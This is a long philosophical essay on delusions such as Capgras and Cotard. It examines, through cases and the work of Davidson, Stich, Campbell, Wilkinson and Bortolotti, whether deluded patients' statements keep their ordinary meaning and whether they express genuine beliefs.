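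Counting only the beliefs that he has consciously considered doesn't help much. The proportion of false beliefs would then depend on what he has been thinking about, and a patient who thinks about little except the impostor would seem to be wrong about most things, even if he could still do his job and find his way home. We would also have to decide how much each belief matters, because a simple count gives the belief that his wife has disappeared the same weight as the belief that the woman is less than ten feet tall, though the first affects his life far more.

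Laurier (1999), in *On the principle of charity and the sources of indeterminacy*, doubts that the truthfulness of belief follows from the principles of radical interpretation, unless we understand the claim in a way that makes it fairly trivial. It would be trivial, for example, if we counted truths like those in the endless list of heights, because even the most deluded person would then have as many true beliefs as we care to list.

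Davidson therefore preferred to say that a belief has a presumption in its favour if it fits with a significant mass of the person's other beliefs. This avoids counting beliefs, but it is awkward for elaborate delusions, whose beliefs may fit together very well. It seems more useful to ask which other beliefs a particular belief depends on, and what happens when the person loses them.

### Mrs T and the assassination

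In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) describes Mrs T, a woman his family employed when he was a child. She followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still told the story often. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, and later what a president did and who George Washington was.

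A few weeks before she died, she could still say what had happened to McKinley: "McKinley was assassinated." But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die. She had forgotten what dying was and couldn't say whether she had died herself. When asked about McKinley again, she was as sure as before that he was assassinated.

Stich asked people whether she still believed it, and nearly all said no. He admits he idealised the case by supposing she had lost only her memories. On that supposition, her one remaining thought about McKinley could still have played its old role, because she would again have inferred that he was dead if someone had restored her other memories. People deny that she has the belief anyway, so they seem to care about the connections the thought actually has, not only those it could have.

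Mrs T's sentence about McKinley was true, and she had hardly any false beliefs on the subject, but she lacked other beliefs to connect it with. LU insisted, falsely, that she had died, but she connected dying with illness and with heaven. LU's statement therefore has a much better claim to express a belief about death than Mrs T's does. This is good evidence that beliefs need connections with other beliefs, but not that those other beliefs must mostly be true.

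There may have been no exact moment when Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Forgetting George Washington can't have ended the belief, since plenty of people who have never heard of him know what an assassination is. When she forgot what presidents do, she lost part of what made the event important, but she could still have believed that somebody had killed McKinley. Once she no longer connected assassination with death, her saying that McKinley was assassinated expressed very little. If she had remembered that an assassination was a terrible thing done with a gun, but not that the victim dies, it would be natural to say that she half believed McKinley was assassinated.

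In *Reply to Egan*, Stich says that ascriptions of content, on his 1983 account, are vague, context-dependent and relative to the observer. A nurse checking whether Mrs T remembered anything from her youth might reasonably say that Mrs T remembered the assassination, while a historian looking for a witness would say that she didn't.

A problem for holism, however, is that if every connection affects what a belief is about, people with different opinions never quite share a belief. Stich imagines future scientists who have a very different theory of hydrogen and say, as we do, that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. Most people he asked thought that this both was and wasn't the same belief as ours. DS and his father had very different opinions about the man in the room, but they were plainly disagreeing about the same man. A holist can say that only some connections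 matter, or that beliefs can be more or less similar, but either way needs something else to explain why DS and his father were talking about one person.

### Whom the impostor belief is about

Another of Stich's examples shows that connections among beliefs can't always settle what a belief is about. Tom, a young man today, has picked up a few facts about President Eisenhower. Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has picked up a few facts about a public figure called Reginald Angell-James. Each knows his man only as "Ike", and by coincidence they remember the same things, including that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Their beliefs are connected in the same ways, but most people say that Tom's are about Eisenhower and Dick's are about Angell-James. The difference is which man their information came from. So if Angell-James never played golf, Dick's belief that Ike played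 a lot of it is false, even though Tom's is true.

What a person is thinking about can also depend on how other people use words. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it affects his wrists and fingers. He then comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints. When his doctor tells him so, he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well. There he would be making no mistake, and he would not be thinking about arthritis, because the people around him use the word differently.

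Stich found less agreement about a similar case. In his example, an American and an Englishman who know almost nothing about salad each say "Chicory is bitter", but the word names different plants in their countries. The people he asked were somewhat inclined to say that the two men had the same belief, but more inclined to say that they didn't. So the evidence that a shared language helps to fix content is weaker than the evidence from the two Ikes.

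Davidson distinguished his theory from those of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name refers to someone through a causal history that the speaker may know nothing about. He remarked that their view makes systematic error more likely. Although this is a disadvantage in an argument against scepticism, it makes the view useful for understanding a delusional patient, because the patient's belief can be about someone even if nearly everything the patient believes about that person is false.

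*A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* (Wilkinson, 2015) applies a related idea to Capgras delusion. A mental file is a store of information about one individual. We open a file when we first encounter someone, add to it as we learn more, and retrieve it when we meet them again. The file is about the person whose presence caused us to open it, however much of the information in it is false. Recognising someone therefore involves connecting them to their existing file as well as noticing that they have the right features. When a woman's husband comes home, she opens a temporary file on the man she can see, retrieves her long-standing file on her husband, and merges the two.

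On this account, a Capgras patient opens a new file and fails to merge it with the old one. Wilkinson adds that the patient may still have all the information about the person's appearance and history, and that the problem is how the patient manages it. This fits DS's remark that the man looked exactly like his father but wasn't him.

It also makes clear whom the belief is about. A man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife has an old file, which he opened when he first met her, and a new one, which he opened on the woman in front of him. He encountered his wife both times, so both files are about her, and he has mistakenly counted one woman as two. Over the following months he may add to the new file that she is an actress, that she comes from abroad and that she wants the house. These additions are all false, but they are still about his wife. When he worries about where his real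 wife has gone, he is thinking about the same woman.

The original Capgras patient, Mme M, is a more extreme example. She believed that an impostor had replaced her husband and that new impostors then kept replacing the old ones, about 80 times by one estimate. If she opened a new mental file each time, she had dozens of files on one man.

The account works less well for the Frégoli delusion, in which a patient believes a stranger is someone she knows in disguise. Wilkinson proposes that she retrieves an old file when she shouldn't. Suppose she does this with hundreds of strangers and stores what she learns from each in her file on a former neighbour. By Wilkinson's rule the file is still about the neighbour, but nearly all the information in it now comes from other people. Someone might reasonably say that it has become a confused file about many people. Capgras delusion doesn't raise this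 difficulty, because the information in both files comes mainly from the same person.

Wilkinson accepts that the files are a metaphor and that talking about them partly redescribes the delusion. He defends the metaphor because it distinguishes the person we are thinking about from what we think about them. That distinction is enough here, although it doesn't explain what went wrong in the patient's brain.

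A file also doesn't determine what the patient believes about the person. It may make the man's belief a belief about his wife, but to believe that she is an impostor, he has to know roughly what an impostor is. Davidson's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, combines holism with externalism. In one of his examples, lightning strikes a dead tree and creates Swampman, an exact replica of Davidson. Swampman behaves just as Davidson did, but Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, because it lacks the right causal history. Mrs T had that history but had lost the connections between her beliefs. Davidson later regretted the Swampman example, and it isn't strong evidence, but delusions give us better reasons to think that content depends on both causal history and connections between beliefs.

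### Three disordered minds

How much of a patient's meaning survives depends less on the number of errors than on the kind of disorder. DS is the easiest case because he had one main false belief, and nearly all his related beliefs and reasoning were sound. A holist can say what DS believed, because DS knew what fathers and impostors are and drew sensible conclusions about them, and an externalist can say whom the belief was about. DS even meets Davidson's strict requirement of general correctness, since he was right about most things anyone would think to ask him.

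Suppose that the woman who read a man's messages of love in licence plates extended her story of love and enemies into a coherent delusional system that explained every letter, visitor and car in the street. Most of her important beliefs about the people around her would be false. On a holist view, her beliefs would still have content, because she would know what messages and enemies are, and each belief would lead her to expect something. But to know that she was thinking about that particular man, we would also need the causal history of her beliefs, which leads back to a man she had met or heard about. The coherence of her beliefs wouldn't be enough, just as the coherence of a novel doesn't make it about a real person.

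If she also believed in a secret society that doesn't exist, we couldn't explain what her belief was about by tracing it back to the society, since nobody could have encountered it. We would still know what she believed, because she understood the general words "secret", "society" and "enemy". Externalism would explain how she acquired those words from the people and things around her, and the rest of the belief's meaning would depend on how she connected them.

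General incoherence raises a different problem. Suppose a husband calls his wife an impostor but uses the word as erratically as the imagined DS who applied it to chairs and the weather. He met his wife forty years ago, and when he says her name he may well still mean her. His words also have their usual meanings in English, so we can say what his sentence means. But this doesn't show that he believes it, just as it didn't in Mrs T's case. Burge's patient misunderstood the word "arthritis" but could still have a belief about arthritis, because he knew a good deal about the disease and accepted correction. The husband does nothing comparable with "impostor". We can therefore still use externalism to identify whom he is talking about, but neither theory lets us attribute to him a determinate belief about her.

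## Whether a delusional patient's words keep their ordinary meaning

Most people with Capgras delusion seem to use "impostor" normally except when talking about one or two people. Unlike the imaginary husband, they don't apply it to chairs. John Campbell nevertheless argued in 2001 that such a patient may not mean what other people mean by "That is not my wife". If he is right, a clinician who takes the sentence at face value may record a belief that the patient doesn't have.

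### Campbell's argument

Campbell's paper, "Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion", deals with the Capgras and Cotard delusions. Applied to a husband with Capgras delusion, the argument has five steps:

1. Someone who understands a word knows how to use it, and this knowledge governs how they reason with it, including what they count as evidence for or against a sentence containing it.
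2. "That is not my wife", as most people mean it, says that the woman in view is a different person from the woman the speaker married. Someone who means this will accept that certain checks could prove him wrong. He could ask her, for example, what they said to each other on the day they met.
3. The patient doesn't carry out these checks, or he ignores the results.
4. The ordinary meaning of the sentence is therefore not governing how he uses it.
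5. So it is doubtful that he means what we would mean by it.

The claim that patients don't check is not true of all of them. The 84-year-old man who demanded to see his wife's identity card made the sort of check that the ordinary meaning calls for. But DS kept calling his father an impostor despite two years of contrary evidence, and the argument applies well enough to patients like him.

Campbell's reasoning about Cotard delusion is similar. "I am dead" ordinarily implies that the speaker has stopped breathing, but a patient may say it while agreeing that she breathes. Either she is irrational or she uses "dead" differently. As Ohlhorst explains in *Rationalism*, Campbell thought that we can ascribe beliefs to her only if we take her to be rational, so he concluded that she uses the word differently. Quine had reasoned the same way about people who seemed to accept contradictions.

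Philosophers disagree about whether Campbell thinks delusions have any content. Roe (2005), in *Dead certainty in the Cotard delusion*, takes him to conclude that they have none, because no consistent content would make the patient rational. Ohlhorst takes him to conclude that they have unfamiliar content. Ohlhorst's reading fits better with the rest of the paper, where Campbell tries to explain how the meanings of a patient's words could have changed.

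### Certainties that nobody tests

The explanation comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which discusses propositions such as "The world has existed for quite a long time" and "This is one hand and this is another". Philosophers call them framework propositions, or hinges, after Wittgenstein's remark that the hinges must stay put if a door is to turn. We don't normally test them, because we take them for granted in every test. A historian dating a letter assumes that the world existed before this morning. If her results implied that it hadn't, she would look for a mistake in them.

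Campbell suggested that a delusion may have this status for the patient. A woman with Cotard delusion would take it as settled that she is dead, just as most people take it as settled that they are alive. This would explain why evidence doesn't change her mind. If someone points out that dead people don't breathe, she will more readily conclude that at least one dead person does than that she is alive.

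Thornton (2008) emphasises in *Why the idea of framework propositions cannot contribute to an understanding of delusions* that framework propositions also help to give words their meanings. If a man with good eyesight looked at his own hand in daylight and sincerely denied that it was a hand, we would wonder whether he knew the word. Campbell thought something like this happens in delusion. Once "I am dead" belongs to the woman's framework, "dead" no longer implies "not breathing", and related expressions such as "my life is over" change meaning too. He compared this to scientific revolutions as the historian Thomas Kuhn described them, in which the two sides cannot fully communicate because their theories give the same terms different meanings.

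Ohlhorst thinks that an atheist and a theist who argue about miracles mean different things by "miracle" and so talk past each other, because the atheist takes miracles to be impossible by definition and the theist takes them to be normal occurrences. But if the theist says that a man once turned water into wine and the atheist says that nobody ever has, they disagree about an event that both can describe. People with different certainties can evidently still contradict each other.

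Campbell also claimed that brain damage produces the delusional belief directly and that the belief then alters the patient's experience. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie pointed out in 2004 that someone could accept this causal claim and reject the one about frameworks, or the reverse. Ohlhorst defends only the claim about frameworks as a general account of delusion, which is the claim that matters for meaning.

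### Bayne and Pacherie's objections

Bayne and Pacherie agreed that delusions resist evidence much as framework propositions do, but they saw no further resemblance. Nobody finds it hard to believe a framework proposition, such as that the world existed last week. Yet patients often recognise that their delusional claims are bizarre. When a clinician describes a stranger who tells the same story about himself, patients frequently call it absurd, and some admit that their own delusion is hard to believe.

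Ohlhorst replies that a delusional hinge concerns only the patient. A woman with Cotard delusion is certain that she is dead although she moves and breathes, but not that dead people in general can move and breathe. By treating herself as an exception, she keeps as many of her old certainties as possible and can still find it absurd when a stranger claims to be dead. This explains her reaction to the stranger, but not why some patients find their own delusion hard to believe. The reply also fits Cotard delusion better than Capgras delusion, since DS's certainty was about his father.

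Bayne and Pacherie also objected that many delusions are too isolated to be a framework. If someone replaced a proposition that other beliefs rely on, we would expect many of those beliefs to change. But patients with a single delusion often revise few of their other beliefs, and some live much of their lives as if the delusion were false. Ohlhorst again appeals to certainties about one person, which the philosopher Danièle Moyal-Sharrock calls personal hinges. Wittgenstein's example was "my name is L.W." Similarly, a man who is certain that God has chosen him need not think that God has chosen anyone else.

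This reply explains why a delusion doesn't change what the patient believes about other people, but not why it changes so little in the patient's own life. If Wittgenstein had become certain that he had a different name, he would have had to explain the name on his passport, his letters and the title pages of his books. A woman who is certain that she is dead ought to change her plans, even if she draws no conclusions about anyone else.

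Bayne and Pacherie thought it obvious what a Capgras patient believes, namely that an impostor has replaced his wife. If the delusion had changed what he meant by "impostor" and "replaced", other people would not understand him so easily. Noordhof, in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, finds such a change in meaning implausible for a similar reason, at least in monothematic delusions. Patients with these delusions know how other people use the words, and seem to understand the words themselves when talking about other things.

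Ohlhorst largely accepts this objection. He thinks patients make a few inferences differently, not that they speak a profoundly different language, and he calls this "local incommensurability". A woman with Cotard delusion, for example, would infer from "My uncle is dead" that he has stopped breathing, but would not infer from "I am dead" that she has.

A difference this small is probably not a difference in meaning. Someone who believes that a saint's body has not decayed in four hundred years makes an exception to her beliefs about dead bodies, but nobody would say that she means something unusual by "dead". The patient's exception is more extreme, but it too can be an exception to a general belief about the dead, and we can describe it without giving the word a new meaning.

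### The man with a power station inside him

Thornton doubts that the content of delusions is as plain as Bayne and Pacherie thought. He describes a delusion reportedly common in the 1980s. A man says there is a nuclear power station inside him, but he has ordinary beliefs about the sizes of power stations and people. Thornton thinks we cannot properly say that the man believes there is a power station inside him, because he doesn't accept what the belief implies about relative sizes.

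There are several ways to look for a single content that fits both the man's claim and his knowledge of sizes:

- **A tiny power station.** This is consistent with what he knows about ordinary ones, and a doctor could test it by asking how big his is. If he says that it is the usual size, the interpretation is wrong.
- **A new meaning for "nuclear power station".** The phrase might mean something that fits inside a person. But when he tells the doctor how big power stations are, he uses the same phrase in its ordinary sense, so we would have to suppose that he switches between two meanings without noticing.
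- **A report of an experience.** He might be trying to describe a feeling of heat or of dangerous energy. Bongiorno and Parrott, in *Delusions and Empiricism*, discuss a general version of this approach, on which "I am dead" might mean something like "I don't feel like I have a body".
- **The ordinary meaning.** He might mean exactly what he says and fail to see, or to care, that it conflicts with what he knows.

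Roe defends the idea that many people with Cotard delusion are reporting an experience. This would explain why they are so certain, since they are in a good position to know how things seem to them. It would also explain why they ignore the fact that they can walk about, which is no evidence against a feeling. But Roe admits that patients who act on their delusions need a further explanation. One woman who said she was dead persuaded her family to buy her a coffin, which would be strange if she were only reporting a feeling.

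We can take the man with the power station at his word and still fit both facts, as long as we don't require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. His claim conflicts with his knowledge of sizes only if he also accepts that nothing can contain an object larger than itself. He presumably does accept this, but he may never have considered all three beliefs together. Much the same is true of the woman who said her husband was both cremated and a patient in the hospital.

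Suppose the doctor goes through the three beliefs with the patient and he still accepts them all. He would then be plainly irrational, but we could say so only because he meant a power station. If he meant something the size of a walnut, his beliefs would be odd but consistent. We would have much better grounds for Thornton's doubt if the patient drew no conclusions from his claim, and had no idea whether the thing inside him produced electricity, was dangerous or would show up on an X-ray.

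### Following someone else's certainties

In a 2000 essay on schizophrenia that drew on Campbell's work, the philosopher Naomi Eilan wanted to explain why delusions are partly intelligible and also extremely strange. One of her examples is a patient's belief that the IRA is out to get him. A listener can imagine being certain of this and follow some of the patient's reasoning, such as why a van parked outside the house would alarm him. But the listener is only supposing it and can't adjust all her own certainties to fit, so she soon can't predict what he will conclude next.

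Eilan also suggested that emotion can turn a strange belief into a framework proposition. Ohlhorst illustrates this with morbid jealousy, which may turn a suspicion that a man could test into a certainty that affects how he interprets everything he sees. Eilan supported the framework proposal, but this suggestion makes it harder to believe that the proposal involves a change of meaning. A man might suspect in March that his partner is unfaithful and be unshakeably certain of it by June. If "unfaithful" had changed its meaning in between, he would be certain of something other than what he had suspected.

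Thornton thinks that even the partial understanding Eilan describes is impossible if delusions are framework propositions. We recognise framework propositions from within our own way of thinking, by noticing what it makes no sense for us to question. Since they help to determine what makes sense, an abnormal one would be nonsense to us. Thornton borrows Wittgenstein's example "Milk me sugar". We could decide that this means "Bring me sugar", but then it would be an ordinary request in odd words. To be as strange as a delusion, it would have to mean something while its words and grammar worked as they normally do in English, and we have no idea what that meaning could be.

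Ohlhorst replies that people are good at imagining unfamiliar frameworks. Mathematicians work with geometries in which space is curved, although we take flat space for granted in everyday life. Thornton also holds that framework propositions, like the rules of grammar, have to be shared. Ohlhorst answers that a clever enough person could play chess alone in their head and still follow the rules. These replies are reasonable, but both examples are very orderly. A geometer can work out what follows from the axioms, and a chess player knows which moves are legal, but a patient who claims to be dead may be unable to say what follows from that.

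Most delusions are not much like "Milk me sugar". "That man is not my father" is an ordinary sentence, and most people can say what would make it true. If Thornton is right that an abnormal framework proposition would be nonsense, our understanding of this sentence is a reason to deny that it is such a proposition, rather than a reason to deny that we understand the patient.

Thornton suggests that philosophers should think of delusion as a breakdown in the background of shared certainties, not as a new certainty within it. John Rhodes and Richard Gipps proposed a similar view in 2008. As Ohlhorst describes their account, the patient has lost the certainties that normally exclude strange ideas, so he can believe something like "I am setting the sun". The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson, who has had delusional episodes, reports that she experienced them as a loss of these certainties, which felt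 like being in the throes of scepticism.

A patient who had lost too many of the certainties that guide their use of words would be harder to interpret than one whose certainties were unfamiliar. The patient with unfamiliar certainties might still use words in a regular way that other people could learn, whereas the other might have no regular use to learn.

Lisa Bortolotti objects that if patients had no certainties to hold their beliefs in place, their delusions should keep changing, but delusions are typically fixed. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs answers this objection for schizophrenia by proposing two stages. The patient's ordinary certainties stop working, and the patient then restores some order by settling on a new one, the delusion. This seems plausible for someone whose whole world has begun to feel unreal, but it doesn't fit DS, who kept his ordinary certainties about nearly everything,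 including what a telephone is and why people need money. Even "I am setting the sun" is fairly easy to understand as meaning that the speaker thinks he is making the sun go down.

### Ordinary words in abnormal sentences

Campbell and his critics argued mainly about words. In *Can delusions be understood linguistically?*, Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna (2016) accept that patients' words keep their usual meanings, and propose that the problem lies in the meaning of the whole sentence. They start from the hypothesis that human thought is linguistic, and that grammar gives combinations of words a kind of meaning that single words lack. Someone who says "The man killed Bill" has said something true or false, which someone who says only "man" has not. They call this kind of meaning propositional, and think that delusional sentences lack it to varying degrees.

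They discuss three examples:

- **"I am Jesus."** "I" refers to the speaker, whatever else may be true of him. He can have a certain name or play a certain role, but they argue that he cannot coherently identify himself, in the first person, with someone he refers to in the third person.
- **"I have a wine glass in my stomach."** This could be true only in the most unusual circumstances, such as a freak accident, and the patient doesn't seem to have any in mind. He has simply put the two things together.
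- **"The Mafia is trying to kill me."** This could easily be true. But in a normal conversation, a claim is connected to what the speakers have already said and to events they can both refer to. Hinzen and colleagues think that the patient's claim lacks these connections and refers only to his own thinking.

In each case the sentence seems normal at first. Hinzen and colleagues contrast these sentences with disorganised speech, "The trains broke and the pond fell in the front doorway", where the words don't fit together because ponds aren't the sort of thing that can fall in doorways.

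Hinzen and colleagues also claim that deluded patients don't put their delusions inside another sentence, as "John thinks that the earth is flat" does with "the earth is flat". Patients, on this account, say "I am Jesus", not "I think I am Jesus" or "It seems as though I am Jesus". To discuss whether a claim is true, a person has to be able to consider that it might be false. If patients cannot put the claim inside another sentence, this might explain why they cannot justify it or give it up.

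Hinzen and colleagues base all this on an analysis of example sentences. They present no new data from patients and do not count how often patients say "I think". They accept that patients can put one sentence inside another when talking about ordinary topics, and they treat less firmly held delusions, which often occur when an illness is beginning or ending, as special cases. They also argue that someone who says "I think I am Jesus" to mean that he is considering the possibility is not deluded. This makes their claim very hard to refute, because any patient who seems to be a counterexample may not count as deluded.

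A simpler explanation for the missing "I think" is that people leave it out when they are sure. Hardly anyone standing in heavy rain says "I think it is raining". Researchers could record interviews and compare how patients state their delusions with how they state other things they are equally sure of. If patients left out "I think" equally often in both cases, there would be no need to suppose that anything was wrong with their grammar.

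The analysis of the three sentences also has problems. If the Mafia really were trying to kill the patient, what he said would be true, so it must still have the kind of meaning that makes sentences true or false. "I am Jesus" has the same form as "I am Mr Smith", which a man with amnesia might say after a hospital mixed up his records. He would be wrong about who he was, but his sentence would have a definite meaning. Hinzen and colleagues would say that this man has only misapplied a description to himself, while the deluded patient has mistaken himself for another person. That may be true, but it is not clear why this difference between their mistakes should deprive only the deluded patient's sentence of its meaning.

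### When misuse is evidence of a different meaning

Campbell's argument depends on how closely people's use of a word must follow their understanding of it. If the argument assumes that people who understand a sentence always check it when they should, that assumption is false. A mother who insists that her son didn't steal the money may refuse to search his room. She knows what stealing is, and she may be refusing because she knows that finding the money there would count against her claim. DS had no obvious motive of this kind, but the mother's case shows that someone can fail to check a claim without having changed its meaning.

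A more reasonable requirement is that people who understand a word can use it properly in a good range of cases. DS met this requirement, since he accepted that the voice on the telephone was his father's and could discuss why anyone would want to impersonate his father. So the requirement is either too strict to be true or weak enough for DS to meet, and neither version gives us a reason to think that he meant something unusual by "father".

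Some apparent misuse is also less serious than it first seems. Roe points out that "I can feel my heart beating" doesn't by itself contradict "I am dead". They conflict only if the patient also believes that a heartbeat is a biological sign of life and that nothing with such signs can be dead. Roe is not sure that clinicians have checked with patients whether they accept both claims. LU, who wondered whether the hospital was heaven, may have thought that dead people can still talk. Many religious people believe this and still know what "dead" means.

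When an interpreter has good reason to change a translation, she can usually find a better one. The translator in Quine's argument replaced "and" with "if … then", and the speakers' apparent mistakes disappeared. Nobody has found such a replacement for "impostor" in Capgras delusion. If DS's "my father" were about a feeling, his denial would be true, but that reading doesn't fit the rest of what he said. If his words have their ordinary meanings, he has one strange false belief and nearly everything else he said makes sense.

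A person can also express a belief using a word he doesn't fully understand, as Burge's patient did when he thought he had arthritis in his thigh. That man accepted his doctor's correction, as patients with delusions usually do not, but the doctor was correcting him about what "arthritis" means. DS would presumably have agreed that an impostor is a person who pretends to be somebody else, but he disagreed with other people about whether the man in the room was one.

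The hardest cases are claims that seem impossible. Roe quotes a patient who said, "I am not and am condemned to going on being nothing forever." As Descartes pointed out, nobody can coherently doubt their own existence while recognising that doubting is a kind of thinking. But an impossible statement can still be intelligible, and we have to understand this one to see that it is self-defeating. To find out whether the patient understands it too, a listener could ask what else doesn't exist. If she says that her sister exists, that unicorns don't, and that she herself existed until last winter, she understands "exist" well enough to have a belief about her own existence, however absurd. If she says that her sister, the chair and the hospital are all nothing too, but still asks her sister to sit on the chair, it is unclear what she means by the word.

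## Whether patients believe what they say

Even if DS's words had their ordinary meanings, he may not have believed what he said. An actor playing a man with Capgras delusion could say the same sentence, with the same meaning, without believing it. So someone can doubt that DS really took his father for an impostor while accepting that his sentence meant what it ordinarily would.

Clutton observes in *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions* that clinicians and cognitive scientists usually take delusions to be beliefs. Philosophers call this the doxastic view. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) defend it in *The Causal Role Argument* but admit that it is not very popular among philosophers. The main objection is that delusions often do only some of the things beliefs do. If you believe that it is raining, you will tend to take an umbrella, expect wet streets, and change your mind if you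 look outside and see a dry pavement. Porcher traces doubts about whether patients fully believe their delusions back to the 1910s, when Jaspers and the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler published their textbooks.

### Five accounts of the attitude

Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, argues that most delusions are beliefs, though very irrational ones. She counts a delusion as a belief when the patient endorses its content, which patients usually show by asserting it with conviction, giving reasons for it and acting on it when it is relevant. Bayne and Pacherie also defend this doxastic view and likewise allow that some delusions may not be beliefs.

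The philosopher Gregory Currie thinks that a man with Capgras delusion only imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife, and mistakes this imagining for a belief. People can imagine things that contradict their beliefs without feeling a need to choose between the two. This would explain why such a man might keep living with the supposed impostor.

Lavin and O'Brien, in *Delusions and Everyday Life*, point out that patients plead with others to take them seriously. One patient with Cotard delusion said, "You don't believe me, no one believes me." Currie can reply that she only thinks she believes it, but it is hard to see how she could make this mistake. Wilkinson (2013), in *Beyond Believing Badly*, cites the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. If you ask me whether I believe that Paris is the capital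 of France, I think about France, not myself. If a patient considers whether the woman in front of him is an impostor and answers yes, he seems already to believe it. For Currie to be right, the patient must have reached his answer in some other way.

Andy Egan proposes a state he calls "bimagination", which has some features of belief and some of imagination. Wilkinson objects that nothing is halfway between the two, because imagining is an episode, whereas a belief is a disposition that a person has even while thinking about something else. Egan could perhaps avoid this objection by talking only about dispositions, such as being disposed to speak like a believer and act like someone who is imagining.

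That would bring him close to Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues in *Mad Belief?* (2012) that a belief can arise in any way at all but must have roughly the effects that beliefs normally have. Someone who believes something is disposed to act, feel and reason as believers typically do. People can fit this pattern more or less well, so in some cases it is not quite right to say either that a patient believes the delusion or that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares this to asking whether a man who is five foot eleven is tall, when the best answer may be to give his height.

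The psychiatrist Germán Berrios went further and called delusions "empty speech acts". On his account, the patient utters a sentence but expresses no content, so there is no attitude to identify. The five accounts lead us to expect different behaviour:

| The patient's state | Action | Inference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The patient generally acts on it, given motive and opportunity. | It leads to further beliefs. | It can change, though perhaps slowly. |
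| Imagining mistaken for belief | It has brief or limited effects, as a film does. | It has little effect on what the patient takes to be real. | The patient feels little pressure to revise it. |
| Between imagining and belief | The patient acts on it in some ways only. | It leads to some further beliefs. | It responds less than a belief would. |
| Partial fit with belief | This varies from patient to patient. | This varies too. | So does this. |
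| Empty speech | The patient's words don't help to explain it. | None. | There is nothing to revise. |

Berrios's account is the easiest to reject as a general theory. LU thought she might have died of flu and wanted to know whether the hospital was heaven, so she was drawing conclusions from her claim. Egan's and Schwitzgebel's accounts are much harder to refute, because almost any mixture of behaviour is compatible with them. They may describe many patients accurately, but they can't predict anything unless they specify which effects of belief will be missing, and when.

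### Patients who act on their delusions and patients who don't

A patient who says that the nurses are poisoning her may still eat the food they bring. Psychiatrists call this double bookkeeping, as though she kept one set of accounts for the delusion and another for everyday life. Bortolotti describes how a man with Capgras delusion can be friendly or even flirtatious with the woman he says has replaced his wife, and do nothing to get his wife back. Some patients who mistake their reflection for a stranger give the stranger their own name.

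Other patients act on their delusions. People who believe they are being persecuted may move house several times to escape spying neighbours, or cut off their friends and families to protect them from government agents. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) reports that 18% of Capgras patients attacked the person they took for an impostor, citing a 1991 review of 260 cases. Wilkinson mentions a young man who thought his stepfather was a robot and decapitated him to look for batteries and microfilm.

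Two patients with the same type of delusion can therefore behave very differently. This makes it unlikely that a single attitude explains every case of Capgras delusion, even if the patients all say the same thing.

Bortolotti argues against the imagination account by pointing to patients who act on their delusions. Someone watching a frightening film may flinch, but the effect rarely lasts long after the film, and it would not make them change jobs and leave town. This seems right, and such actions are good evidence that many people with delusions of persecution believe them.

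Like Coltheart and colleagues, Bortolotti explains some failures to act by a loss of motivation, and adds that conflicting attitudes can also hold a patient back. Apathy might explain why a man does not search for his wife, but it doesn't explain why he flirts with the woman he calls an impostor. The patient who eats the food she says is poisoned is harder to assess. If she is hungry and has nothing else to eat, she may believe it is poisoned and take the risk. If we offered her a sealed packet of biscuits, and she showed no preference for it and enjoyed her dinner, we would have good reason to doubt that she believed the nurses were poisoning her.

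### Bad moves and illegal moves

Wilkinson uses chess to distinguish two ways a patient can fall short of what we expect of a believer. Leaving your queen where your opponent can take it for nothing is a bad move, but moving your bishop like a rook is not a chess move at all. Similarly, someone who breaks what Wilkinson calls an evaluative norm of belief is a bad believer, while someone who breaks a constitutive norm does not believe the thing in question.

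Currie thinks delusions fail to be beliefs partly because they lack supporting evidence and resist contrary evidence. Wilkinson counts both failures as ways of believing badly. He imagines a scientist who implants a belief by manipulating someone's brain. The person has no evidence for it, but if they act on it in the right way, it is still a belief. Extremist cults produce beliefs by methods that are hardly more rational, and some of their members die for those beliefs.

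Wilkinson treats action differently. He borrows Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as "the maps whereby we steer". On this view, a belief can be inaccurate, but a state that a person is not disposed to act on at all isn't a belief. Wilkinson therefore rejects part of Currie's argument but thinks the doxastic view still faces a problem, because he holds that Capgras patients never worry about where the missing person is or whether they are safe. "Never" is probably too strong, since Barrett and Wright (2015), reviewing Bortolotti's book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, note that some of these patients accept the replacement of a spouse calmly while others are highly distressed.

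When a patient really is unconcerned, Wilkinson suggests that we could have misidentified the content of his attitude as well as the attitude itself. The patient may not believe exactly that someone he loves is missing. Wilkinson would rather ask how the patient takes the world to be than assume that his sentence describes this and ask only whether he believes the sentence.

Wilkinson also argues that when actions and words conflict, actions are better evidence of belief. A man risks little by saying that a bridge is safe, compared with crossing it. But patients often risk a lot by speaking. A man who tells his doctor that his wife is an impostor may lose his marriage or end up in hospital. If he keeps saying it anyway, his words are stronger evidence of belief than the remark about the bridge.

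### Bortolotti's argument against a background of rationality

Bortolotti (2005), in *Delusions and the Background of Rationality*, used delusions to challenge Davidson's claim that we can ascribe irrational beliefs only to someone who is largely rational. She argued that patients seem to be genuine believers, because we can explain their actions by their beliefs and desires. If we learn that a man thinks his neighbours are spies, we can understand why he has moved house three times and predict that he will be suspicious of his next neighbours. But according to Bortolotti, people with delusions do not meet Davidson's conditions for a background of rationality. If they still have beliefs, then having beliefs does not require that background.

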